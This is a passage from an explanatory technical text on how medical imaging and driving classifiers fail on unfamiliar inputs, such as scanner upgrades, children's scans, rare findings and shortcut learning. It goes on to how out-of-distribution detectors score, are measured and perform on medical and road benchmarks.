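Kheiron therefore set two thresholds, 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. The researchers tried them on 45,444 examinations that Kheiron had not used to set them:

| | Screening recall rate | Cancers flagged, out of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 |
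| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

The repair was only partial, because a rate of 13.0% is still above the 9% limit that UK screening sets for two human readers with arbitration, although Mia also flagged more cancers than the first reader. The repair also depended on examinations with known outcomes from the upgraded machines, which a hospital doesn't have immediately after an upgrade. So few cancers had been found since the upgrade that the researchers had to supply Kheiron with 35 extra cases to get a stable threshold.

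In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists says a hospital was using the tool when an upgrade tripled its screening recall rate to nearly 50%. This account merges results from two thresholds. The rate tripled at the site-specific threshold, but ended well below 50%. The figure near 50% came from Kheiron's original threshold, and the upgrade cannot account for it. Only 10,256 of the examinations came after the upgrade, so even if Mia had flagged all of them, it must also have flagged at least 36% of the earlier ones. The original threshold was therefore already wrong for Grampian before the upgrade, which then made the first site-specific replacement wrong too.

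Recognition largely held up, because Mia could still distinguish cancers from healthy breasts. The failure was in detecting that the images had changed. Mia scored the new images on the old scale, and the researchers discovered the change from their monthly plot, not from an alert. Mia was not in clinical use, so there was no fallback or human reply.

A small upgrade can matter this much because the machine's software turns the detector's readings into a picture, and changes in version 1.8 may have altered how the pictures looked. A software version can also be rare in training data even when the manufacturer is common. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a collection of about 40,000 mammography studies, 71.3% of them from Hologic machines. One software version of an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, accounted for 45.8% of the collection, while versions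 1.7 and 1.8 of the Selenia Dimensions accounted for 1.8% and 2.5%. Kheiron's training data may have had a different mix.

Google's system, whose thresholds two London services had to reset, also flagged more examinations from the Selenia Dimensions. In the retrospective part of *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, it flagged 10.9% of examinations from that machine and 6.3% of those from the Lorad Selenia. The women examined on the two machines may also have differed, so the change of machine may not explain the whole gap.

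### A machine that lowered the scores

Unfamiliar equipment can also push scores down, which is more dangerous because a drop in alarms can be mistaken for an improvement. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme through ProFound AI, a commercial tool that scores each one from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines. The gap remained after adjusting for the women's age, breast density and medical history. Even cancers that radiologists had found had a median score of only 28 on the Philips machines, compared with 75 on Siemens and 74 on GE.

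With a single threshold of 23 for all machines, the tool failed to flag 12 of the 33 cancers found on Philips machines, 2 of 62 on Siemens and 2 of 20 on GE. Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 still left 8 of the 33 unflagged. Blum and colleagues chose each threshold on the same mammograms they used to test it, which tends to make results look better than they would on new mammograms.

These numbers are small, and the test favours the radiologists because they had found most of the cancers it counts. The tool flagged 10 of the 15 cancers that came to light within a year of screening. But it did not flag a quarter of the known cancers in one machine's images, so it is poorly suited to reading that machine's images alone. Blum and colleagues suggest that programmes may have to stop using such a tool on some machines.

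The researchers suspect that the tool was trained on too few Philips images. An executive at iCAD, which makes the tool, told them that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The company has not published details of this, and differences in image processing could also be responsible. The tool's licence covered all three machine models in the programme, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known that scores meant different things on different machines.

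The screening recall rate gives good warning of a shift that raises scores, because a screening service would soon notice if its software began to flag three times as many women. A shift that lowers scores is easier to miss. At the common threshold, this tool flagged only 5.0% of women on the Philips machines, and a service might welcome such a low rate.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled six comparisons of screening with and without AI and found no clear overall change in recall rates, so the two cases above do not show that AI tools usually raise them. On average, the recall rate with AI was 0.95 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.12), and the ratios for individual programmes ranged from 0.79 to 1.13. The review attributes the differences between programmes to where each set its threshold and how it settled disagreements between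 readers.

Results can also change because a company updates the tool, even when the scans stay the same. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to software that measures lung nodules, small spots on a chest CT that may be early cancers. An audit ran the same scans through both versions, which disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. Because the inputs were identical, this was not an OOD failure, but in day-to-day use a hospital would see the same sudden change in results as in Grampian. The hospital can find out whether the tool or the images changed by rerunning stored scans.

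### Children's scans and adult software

Companies have developed most imaging tools for adults. In *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients*, Sammer (2022), chair of an American College of Radiology working group, noted that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared only 6 of 193 listed tools for use in children. All six processed or measured images, and none was for triage, detection or diagnosis.

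In 2022 the ACR also issued a public warning about triage software and children, but accounts of the events behind it differ. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, the ACR warned of a tool that missed a haemorrhage inside a child's skull. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a warning about software that moved important findings in children down the queue, delaying their care. Sammer's post describes hospitals that ran triage software only on adults. In "at least a couple instances", staff took the absence of a flag on a child's scan to mean that the software had found nothing, when nobody had run it on that scan. Sammer calls these reports anecdotes and mentions no haemorrhage, so they may concern other events.

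The accounts differ on what failed. If the tool examined the child's scan and missed the bleeding, the classifier failed, and an OOD detector might have flagged the scan as unlike the adult ones. If nobody ran the tool, the failure was in the human reply. A detector could not have helped in that case, because it would never have received the scan, but a visible "not analysed" label might have helped.

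The Royal College of Radiologists describes a similar event in a teaching case, which it labels both a hypothetical illustration and an anonymised clinical example. A child with a haemorrhage has a head CT in a busy emergency department. The triage tool is not approved for children and does not move the scan up the list. The radiographer sees the abnormality but does not report it, assuming that the tool will flag the scan, and the diagnosis comes several hours late. The department then moves every child's head CT to the top of the list. The case may draw on a real event, but it cannot count as evidence that such a delay occurred.

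Staff often cannot look up whether a tool suits children. The Royal College of Radiologists cites a 2025 study in which it was unclear whether 41% of devices were suitable for children. Laborie and colleagues cite a review that found only four of 213 regulated radiology devices clearly labelled for children. Across all of medicine, *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* found that 4.4% of AI devices marketed in the US had a label specifically for patients aged 0 to 17.

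A label saying that an AI device can be used in children is weak evidence that it was tested on them. Laborie and colleagues report that of 149 AI devices labelled for use in children in 2024, 28 had validation data that included children and 22 had data from adults only. There was no information for the other 99.

Tools trained on adults have usually done worse when tested on children. Laborie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies that applied adult-trained software to children's scans without adapting it, and all but two reported a drop in performance. Tools for finding lung nodules detected 68% to 100% of them in adults and 26% to 68% in children. The drop was largest in children aged two and under. Some of the studies reused the same patients, and many relied on selected cases from one hospital, so the review amounts to fewer than 20 independent tests. Still, the direction of the effect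 is hard to dismiss because performance dropped across X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound.

*Lack of children in public medical imaging data* describes an experiment in which researchers trained classifiers on four collections of adult chest X-rays to recognise an enlarged heart, then tested them on X-rays of healthy children. Among children under 11, the classifiers reported an enlarged heart more often the younger the child was, whichever collection they had been trained on. The false positives remained after the researchers adjusted the contrast of the children's images to match the adult ones.

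The likely reason is that a healthy infant's heart takes up a larger share of the chest than a healthy adult's, so it looks enlarged by adult standards. Correcting the image's brightness or contrast can't fix this, because proportions that indicate disease in an adult are normal in an infant. The classifier may also be confident in its wrong answer, since the feature it responds to is present in the image. A hospital that knows the patient's age can avoid this error with a rule that excludes young children's scans.

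### Rare and critical findings

An adult on a familiar scanner can still have a disease that the training data hardly covered. Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues looked for such gaps in a commercial chest X-ray tool that a hospital group near Toronto was considering (*The Challenge Dataset*, 2022). The tool labels each X-ray normal or abnormal so radiologists can read the abnormal ones first. Its developer reported that it flagged 95.9% of abnormal X-rays (its sensitivity).

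Sanayei and colleagues assembled 410 X-rays from their own hospitals. On the 250 most recent, which represented everyday work, the tool's sensitivity was 75.2%. The team chose the other 160 to be difficult, and among these the tool flagged 21 of 40 X-rays with critical findings and 10 of 20 with unusual findings. Three classifiers that the team trained on public datasets did no better on these groups. All four models missed an obvious pneumomediastinum, air in the central part of the chest that can signal a surgical emergency.

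Rarity explains only part of this. The tool also flagged only 10 of 20 X-rays that contained a single finding, and single findings need not be unusual. The tool needs to detect just one finding to flag an X-ray as abnormal, so it is more likely to flag X-rays with several. If it detects each finding half of the time, independently of the others, it will flag 50% of X-rays with one finding and 75% of those with two. A high average sensitivity can therefore be due to patients with several findings. The groups of 20 are also very small, so the true sensitivity behind a result of 10 out of 20 could plausibly be between 27% and 73%.

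Poor image quality did not have the same effect. The tool flagged 16 of 20 abnormal X-rays that radiologists had described as poor quality, about the same share as in everyday work. A safeguard that checks only for blur, rotation and bad exposure would have let most of the difficult cases through.

The developer also built the tool to look for only ten kinds of abnormality in the lungs, the lining around them and the central chest, whereas the hospitals wanted to sort X-rays by whether anything at all was wrong. Three of the four models labelled the X-ray of a patient with sickle cell disease as abnormal, but none identified the typical changes in the bones. One of the three reported a cloudy area in the lung that was not there, though its "abnormal" label would still count as correct.

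In use, these recognition failures could have sent an urgent X-ray to the back of the queue. Sanayei and colleagues found them in a test environment before any patient depended on the tool. The full set of 410 X-rays, both everyday and difficult, equals about 1% of the number the hospitals take in a year.

Tools with a narrower task show similar gaps. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* compared Viz.ai ICH, a commercial detector of bleeding inside the skull, with neuroradiologists' reports on 4,203 head CTs from one institution. The tool detected 85% of all cases with bleeding, 94% of those with bleeding within the brain tissue, and 44% of those with bleeding into the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled chambers. Researchers use the term hidden stratification when a good average conceals a subgroup in which a classifier does badly. Having few training examples could explain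 the low figure, but so could the size of the bleeds, since the tool did better on larger and more recent ones.

A hospital can set a detector to miss very little, but the detector will then raise more false alarms. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, a detector built into a CT scanner found 51 of 52 haemorrhages in a trauma emergency department. It also flagged 39 scans that showed no haemorrhage, so only 57% of its flags were correct. The ACR warns that staff may mistake a triage result for a diagnosis when no radiologist is available to check it. Staff who did so with this detector's flags would often be wrong.

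### Right answers for the wrong reason

Some classifiers do well in testing without recognising the disease, because they rely on something that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not part of it. This is called shortcut learning. The shortcut stops working on images where the disease and the accompanying feature don't appear together.

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026) traces recognition of the problem in chest X-rays to a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who tested a pneumonia classifier at several hospitals and found that its performance varied between them. The model appeared to use signs of which hospital an X-ray came from. These signs help predict pneumonia if it is much more common in one hospital's X-rays than in another's.

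Suppose developers pool 1,000 X-rays from hospital A, where 300 show pneumonia, with 1,000 from hospital B, where 10 do. A classifier that gives every X-ray from A the same high score and every X-ray from B the same low score, whatever the lungs look like, would reach an area under the curve of 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A test set drawn from the pooled data would not reveal the problem, because the link between hospital and disease holds there too. On X-rays from either hospital alone, the classifier's area under the curve would be 0.5.

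In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues found the same weakness in classifiers that seemed to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays. According to the review, the models relied on features related to where the images came from. Sanayei and colleagues cite one such classifier whose area under the curve fell by 0.30 when it moved from one public dataset to another. These were research models, so the results show how a test can mislead but don't measure how often commercial tools fail.

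After the external dataset revealed a problem, DeGrave and colleagues used explanation methods to find out what the models were responding to. Many of these methods produce a heat map of the parts of the image that most affected the model's answer. The review warns against relying on the maps alone, because some methods produce maps that depend little on the model or its training data.

A more direct test compares X-rays with and without the suspected shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a classifier may learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapse. It would then miss untreated patients, whom it is most important to find in triage. Sanayei and colleagues gave their four models 20 X-rays of collapsed lungs with a tube and 20 without. The commercial tool flagged 12 in each group. One of the other models flagged 14 with a tube and 10 without,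 and another flagged 10 with and 12 without. The commercial tool showed no sign of relying on the tube, but a moderate reliance could easily go undetected with 20 X-rays in each group.

Vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words, can also use the question as a shortcut. If it mentions a fever and a cough, "pneumonia" is a reasonable guess without an X-ray. Testers can measure this by leaving the image out. The model should then reply that there is nothing to examine, and if it describes a finding anyway, it has failed silently. If a model scores almost as well without the images, its scores are poor evidence that it can read images.

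### Why few failures become public

The Tempe crash was obvious at once, and the car had recorded it in detail, but a missed cancer comes to light only when the patient develops symptoms or returns for the next screening, which in the UK is three years later. By then the hospital may have changed its software or machines. A radiologist has usually read the same scan, so the miss may be recorded as human error.

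Researchers also have to wait to find out which patients had cancer. The retrospective study of Google's system counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months after screening. The team had no such outcomes when it reset the thresholds in the live trial, so it used the screening recall rate instead. Screening found 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in the live trial, so a single week contained too few to show whether the system had begun to miss more.

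Some failures also go unnoticed because nobody has looked for them. Of the 717 radiology devices authorised in the US for which *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* gives figures, only 33 had been tested prospectively, that is, on patients as they arrived rather than on stored scans. Hospital audits and adverse-event reports provide some of the missing evidence, but investigations as detailed as the one in Tempe are rare. The small number of published cases is therefore weak evidence that failures are uncommon.

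The published cases also over-represent errors that cause extra work. Staff notice when software flags too many scans, but they have to search for missed disease, and a small search often finds none. At the common threshold, the tool in the Swiss study left about 5,480 mammograms from the Philips machines unflagged, and 12 of them contained a cancer that radiologists had found. An auditor who rechecked 100 of these mammograms at random would have had about an 80% chance of finding none of the 12.

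## Detecting that an input is unfamiliar

In Grampian, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector might have flagged the first scan from the upgraded mammography machines, before the change appeared in a monthly plot. Detectors differ mainly in the source of their unfamiliarity score. Most derive it from the classifier they monitor, which limits what they can detect.

### How detectors score an input

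The simplest detector uses the classifier's largest class probability. If the classifier gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$, the unfamiliarity score is

$$u_{\text{prob}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

The pedestrian picture with scores of 4, 1 and 0 had a top probability of 0.94, so its unfamiliarity is 1 − 0.94 = 0.06. This takes almost no extra computation. But a picture with scores of −6, −9 and −10 also gets 0.06, since softmax depends only on the differences between the scores.

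The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy is −4.07 for scores of 4, 1 and 0, and 5.93 for scores of −6, −9 and −10. A higher energy means a less familiar input, so this detector can distinguish the two pictures. Its weakness is that ordinary training rewards only the differences between scores, so that training doesn't force all the scores to be low when a picture shows something new.

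Other detectors look one step earlier in the network. Before it computes the class scores, a network turns the image into a list of numbers called features, often several hundred of them, written here as $f(x)$. Developers can pass all the training images through the network, record their features and measure how far a new image lies from them. The Mahalanobis distance does this with a mean $\mu_c$ for each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together:

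$$u_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose there are two unrelated features, and within a class the first typically varies by 1 and the second by 0.1. An image that differs from the class mean by 1 in only the first feature gets a score of 1, which is unremarkable, while an image that differs by 1 in only the second gets a score of 100.

The Mahalanobis distance works best if each class forms a single oval cloud. A nearest-neighbour detector drops that assumption and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training image, $x_{(k)}$:

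$$u_{\text{near}}(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

In exchange, the car or hospital has to store the features of the training images and search them for every new input.

Reconstruction error is a way to detect unfamiliar images without a classifier. Developers train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it as $\hat{x}$, on familiar images only. The score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. The emergency-braking system SMIRK has a detector of this kind. Unfamiliar images should be hard to rebuild, but a plain image, such as a nearly black scan, can be easy to rebuild even if it is unfamiliar. A small strange object in a familiar scene also adds little to the total error. Generative models that estimate how probable an image is have a related problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection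 Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which such models assigned higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

The last family trains several classifiers on the same data from different random starting points and measures how much they disagree. With $M$ models, $p^{(m)}$ for the probabilities from model $m$ and $\bar{p}$ for their average, a common score is

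$$u_{\text{ens}}(x) = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)}), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose there are two models and two classes. If both models give each class 50%, the score is 0 because their predictions are the same, even though each is uncertain. If one model gives the first class 100% and the other gives the second class 100%, the average is again 50% each, but the score is 0.69. The method can therefore separate a blurred but familiar image from one on which the models differ because their training did not determine the answer. It takes $M$ times as much computation as a single model, and it misses any input on which all the models make the same mistake.

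### Measuring a detector

Every detector must balance missing unfamiliar inputs against raising false alarms on familiar ones, and its threshold sets that balance. Researchers therefore often rate detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which covers all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a detector that tends to give familiar inputs the higher scores falls below that.

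A car or a clinic, however, runs the detector at a single threshold. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection measures performance at one such threshold. Developers set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then measure the share of familiar inputs it also flags. For some benchmarks, they instead set it so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. Both figures are often abbreviated FPR95, so readers have to check which one a paper reports.

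Neither measure depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, but the usefulness of a flag does. Suppose 100 of a million inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector has 95% detection with 5% false alarms. It flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and 49,995 of the 999,900 familiar ones. That makes about 50,000 flags, of which 95, or 0.2%, are genuine. A person checking them would open more than 500 for each genuine one. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is unfamiliar, $d$ is the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, the genuine share of flags is

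$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}$$

A detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and falsely flags 5% of familiar ones has an AUROC of 0.99, if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. That would be an excellent result in a paper. But if only about 1 in 10,000 inputs is unfamiliar, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the detector's flags to be correct. Even a test with no false alarms would need about 30,000 independent familiar inputs to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence.

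After a lasting shift, a much larger share of the same detector's flags are genuine. If a scanner upgrade makes 100 of every 1,000 scans unfamiliar, the detector raises 95 genuine flags and 45 false ones, so about two thirds are genuine. The hospital could notice the shift without judging individual flags, because the share of scans flagged would jump from 5% to 14%. Gradual drift is harder to see and belongs with monitoring after release. How to handle a single flagged scan is a separate decision that depends on the harm of withholding an answer.

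### Video frames and several sensors

A car's camera records continuous video, so at ten frames per second, a million frames from one camera cover about 28 hours. If 50,000 of those frames were falsely flagged, the car would get a false flag every two seconds on average, which is too often for it to brake each time.

Acting only when several frames in a row are flagged may do little to reduce false alarms, because consecutive frames are nearly the same picture. A reflection on a wet road that sets off the detector in one frame will probably do so in the next. If errors were independent from frame to frame, requiring three flags in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.0125%, while detection on any three frames would fall from 95% to 86%. But if a false flag has a 95% chance of repeating in each following frame, 4.5% of frames would still begin a run of three, and the rule would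 delay detection by two frames.

Correlation between frames also means that the counts overstate the number of separate events. If each false alarm lasts two seconds, the 50,000 false flags amount to 2,500 episodes, or about 90 an hour, which is still far too many. The 100 unfamiliar frames might all show one mattress, in view for ten seconds. A detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar frames could flag nearly every object at some point, or it could flag most objects in every frame and miss a few entirely. Both detectors would get the same score on a benchmark of individual frames, but the second would let a car drive into an object it never flagged. False alarms per hour and the share of objects flagged in time to stop are better measures of a driving system.

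Extra sensors help to the extent that they fail for different reasons. With two independent detectors of the kind described, flagging an input only when both detectors flag it gives 90% detection and 0.25% false alarms, while flagging it when either does gives 99.75% detection and almost 10% false alarms. Real sensors share some causes of failure. Thick fog, for example, impairs both cameras and lidar, though it affects radar much less. Comparing sensors can also reveal errors without reference to any training distribution. If lidar measures a solid surface 20 metres ahead where the camera network detects only empty road, one of them must be wrong.

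### Results on medical images

*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) compared confidence scores on four biomedical tasks under a range of shifts, checking whether the scores were low when the classifier was wrong. None of the methods could reliably prevent silent failures, which are wrong answers without a low score to flag them. Later work has tested more detectors on more kinds of shift, and the results depend heavily on which information the detector uses.

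The broadest of these tests is by Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*. They took 24 detectors that can be added to a finished classifier and ran them with three classifiers. One looks for dividing cells in tissue slides, one names the instrument in video frames of gallbladder surgery, and one separates brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. The unfamiliar images that matter most are the "near" ones, which resemble the training images but should make the classifier unreliable, such as another type of cancer, other surgical instruments, or a brain with a stroke. The AUROC on these images was:

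| Detector | Tissue slides | Surgical video | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Energy score | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Mahalanobis, last feature layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The detectors that rely on class scores performed close to chance. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, maximum class probability also accepted an average of 92% of the near-unfamiliar ones, compared with 51% for the Mahalanobis distance on the last layer and 12% for the version that uses several layers. Dropout, which approximates an ensemble with less computation by running one network repeatedly with some units switched off at random, did no better than maximum class probability.

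A classifier can be more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. In the surgical videos, the classifier's average probability was 79% when it labelled a familiar image "grasper", but 94% when it gave that label to frames from robotic operations on pigs, with instruments it had never been trained on. Gutbrod and colleagues found that the features of these frames lay mostly near those of the grasper class. Any detector that treats high confidence as a sign of familiarity will, on average, rate these frames as more familiar than the familiar images.

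The top result should be treated with caution because the several-layer detector learns how to weight its layers from a validation set that includes unfamiliar images. The team also tuned the other detectors' settings on images from the same near-unfamiliar sources. A hospital cannot tune a detector on kinds of images it does not anticipate. The early layers of a network also respond to edges and colours, so the several-layer detector is very good at identifying images from another device. It did much worse on tissue slides from the same scanner and laboratory, where only the type of cell had changed.

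In a case like Grampian, though, a hospital would want a detector that is sensitive to devices. On tissue slides that differed from the training slides mainly in the scanner, the several-layer detector reached 0.99, while the Mahalanobis distance on the last layer reached 0.59 and maximum class probability 0.53. Nobody has published such a test for the mammography upgrade, but the slide result at least makes it plausible that a detector could have detected the new software, and that Mia's own scores would have been a poor way to detect it.

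Images that people would call very unfamiliar were not always easy to detect. With the surgical classifier, the last-layer Mahalanobis detector scored 0.76 on other instruments but only 0.51 on pictures of bowel polyps and cataract surgery. The classifier labelled many of the polyp pictures "no instrument", with more confidence than it had on familiar frames. Pictures of polyps usually contain no instrument, so the classifier may often have been correct even though the detector failed to flag the pictures as unfamiliar.

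Detectors do better when developers can show them examples of what to reject. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, built a detector for a model that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. The model usually outlined a tumour even on scans without lung cancer. The detector takes features from the regions around these outlines and passes them to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They trained the forest on familiar and unfamiliar scans, and as few as 20 of each were enough. The AUROC was above 0.93 for chest scans of patients with other conditions, such as a blood clot in the lung, and above 0.99 for scans of other parts of the body. It was also above 0.94 for scans of patients with COVID-19 and with breast cancer, two kinds that the forest had not been trained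 to reject. This result is more important because it suggests that the forest learned something beyond the particular examples. Both kinds are still CT scans of patients with a known disease, so the result is little evidence that the detector would catch a fault nobody has thought of.

Very simple methods are enough when the task is only to reject the wrong kind of picture. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, tested two filters for telling ordinary photographs of the retina from other images, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and other types of eye scan. One filter used 39 hand-designed measurements, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark, and the other was a deep network. Both had an AUROC of 1.000.

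In VUNO's external test, the simple filter was 98.5% to 99.9% accurate, depending on image resolution. But only 597 of the 15,234 images were retinal photographs, so a filter that rejected everything would have been 96% accurate. The external datasets also include a skin collection and an endoscopy collection that are listed as training data, which weakens the test further. VUNO reports that the simple filter was up to six times faster than the deep network, at 31 milliseconds against 183, but loading the model and the image took 173 of the network's milliseconds. Keeping the network in memory would remove most of that difference.

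A filter of this kind would stop a chest X-ray sent to an eye-disease classifier by mistake, but not a retinal photograph that shows a disease missing from the classifier's list.

### Results on road obstacles

For driving, researchers usually have the detector mark the unfamiliar pixels in an image, because a strange object may fill only a tiny part of the scene. The best-known test is *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), by Chan, Lis and colleagues. One of its two parts shows obstacles on the road and scores only the road area. The benchmark's main measure is average precision, which is the share of flagged pixels that are actually unfamiliar, averaged over thresholds. Unlike the AUROC, this measure drops when unfamiliar pixels are rare.

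Maximum class probability reached an average precision of about 16% on the obstacles. By 2023 the best methods, including RbA by Nayal and colleagues, had passed 90%. Many of them train on street scenes into which developers have pasted objects from other photographs, so the network learns to recognize objects that don't belong. Much of the gain on road scenes, as on the lung scans, came from giving the detector examples of unfamiliar inputs.

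These scores are far better than those for near-unfamiliar medical images, but they don't measure everything a car needs. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of half a million road pixels flags 500, enough to form a phantom object if they lie together. Large obstacles also dominate a pixel count. A nearby crate that covers 10,000 pixels counts as much as 100 distant crates that cover 100 pixels each, even though the distant crates are the ones the car still has time to avoid. The benchmark therefore also scores whole obstacles. Because it consists of still pictures, it cannot show how early a detector would flag an obstacle as the car approaches.

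### Whether familiar data can teach a detector

Two objections go deeper than poor scores. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that under some conditions no learning method can succeed, however much familiar data it gets. Let $R_{\text{in}}$ be the error rate on familiar inputs, where a false alarm counts as an error, and $R_{\text{out}}$ the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass without a flag. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is unfamiliar, the overall error is

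$$R_\alpha = (1-\alpha) R_{\text{in}} + \alpha R_{\text{out}}$$

The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so they provide no information about $\alpha$. The learning method must therefore produce one detector that is close to the best possible for every value of $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is zero, the detector's $R_{\text{in}}$ must be close to the lowest possible, and when $\alpha$ is close to one, its $R_{\text{out}}$ must be. A single detector can meet both requirements only if they don't conflict.

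Catching unfamiliar inputs and avoiding false alarms conflict whenever familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. Suppose 2% of the scans in the training distribution look exactly like scans of a disease that is missing from the classifier's list. A detector that flags this appearance raises false alarms on 2% of familiar scans, and one that doesn't flag it misses the new disease. Which is better depends on how common the new disease is, which can't be determined from the training data. Fang and colleagues proved that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detectors of limited flexibility fail if unfamiliar inputs can be anything outside the familiar range.

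They also prove that detection is learnable under other conditions, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite and the method can choose among practically all detectors. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so vast that this result doesn't guarantee a useful detector from any dataset a company could collect. In practice, much as in Zhao's proof about labels, successful detection has to rely on an assumption about what the unfamiliar inputs will be like. The pasted road obstacles and the 20 unfamiliar lung scans are two ways to supply that assumption.

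Li and colleagues object to the usual methods, though not to the task, because the methods don't measure whether an input came from the training distribution. A detector based on class probabilities measures whether the classifier is unsure which class to choose, so it can flag a familiar X-ray that is ambiguous. A detector based on features measures whether the input produces unusual features. Both can miss an unfamiliar object if it has the features that the classifier uses to tell its classes apart.

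Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features it computed for them overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of only 0.54. In larger tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained an "oracle" on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on, yet even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups in the harder sets. They treat its remaining error as the minimum for any method that uses those features, but the oracle was a linear classifier, so a more flexible one might do better.

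Li and colleagues also found that most features hinder detection. Keeping only the combinations of features that best separated one unfamiliar set raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the selection that was best for one set made detection of other sets worse, so a developer who does not know what the unfamiliar inputs will be cannot know which features to keep. They argue that larger models, ensembles and training on sample outliers do not remove the mismatch either.

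Confidence scores are sometimes useful even though they measure doubt about the answer rather than whether the input is unfamiliar. A hospital mainly wants to catch wrong answers, and an ambiguous scan is worth handing to a radiologist even if it came from a familiar machine. But because the scores don't measure unfamiliarity, they don't help when a classifier labels an unfamiliar input confidently and wrongly, as the surgical classifier did when it labelled robotic instruments "grasper" at 94%. Catching these silent failures is the main reason for having a detector.

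The evidence from medical images supports a narrower version of the objection that classifiers discard information a detector needs. Different layers discard different information, and the detector that also used early layers detected changes of scanner that were barely detectable from the last layer. Its advantage was smaller when only the type of cell changed. A detector built from a classifier seems able to detect many changes in how images look, but much less able to detect a new kind of object in a familiar kind of image.

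### Tesla's degradation detection

The US road safety regulator is investigating a Tesla system, already in millions of cars, that is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. Tesla added this degradation detection system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies on cameras alone, steers and brakes under the driver's supervision, so it is a driver assistance system and not an automated driving system (ADS).

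Such a visibility monitor has a narrower task than a general OOD detector because it looks for a known list of problems, and developers can collect labelled examples of each. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, lists glare, fog and airborne dust, and describes such conditions as "relatively common during vehicle operation". An image washed out by low sun may therefore be well inside the training distribution, and a general OOD detector could rate it as familiar even if it contains too little information to show the car ahead. A visibility monitor, in turn, should not react to a pickup towed backwards across two lanes in clear light, because the cameras can see it clearly even though the scene is unusual. A car needs both kinds of check, and the Tesla case is evidence only about visibility monitoring.

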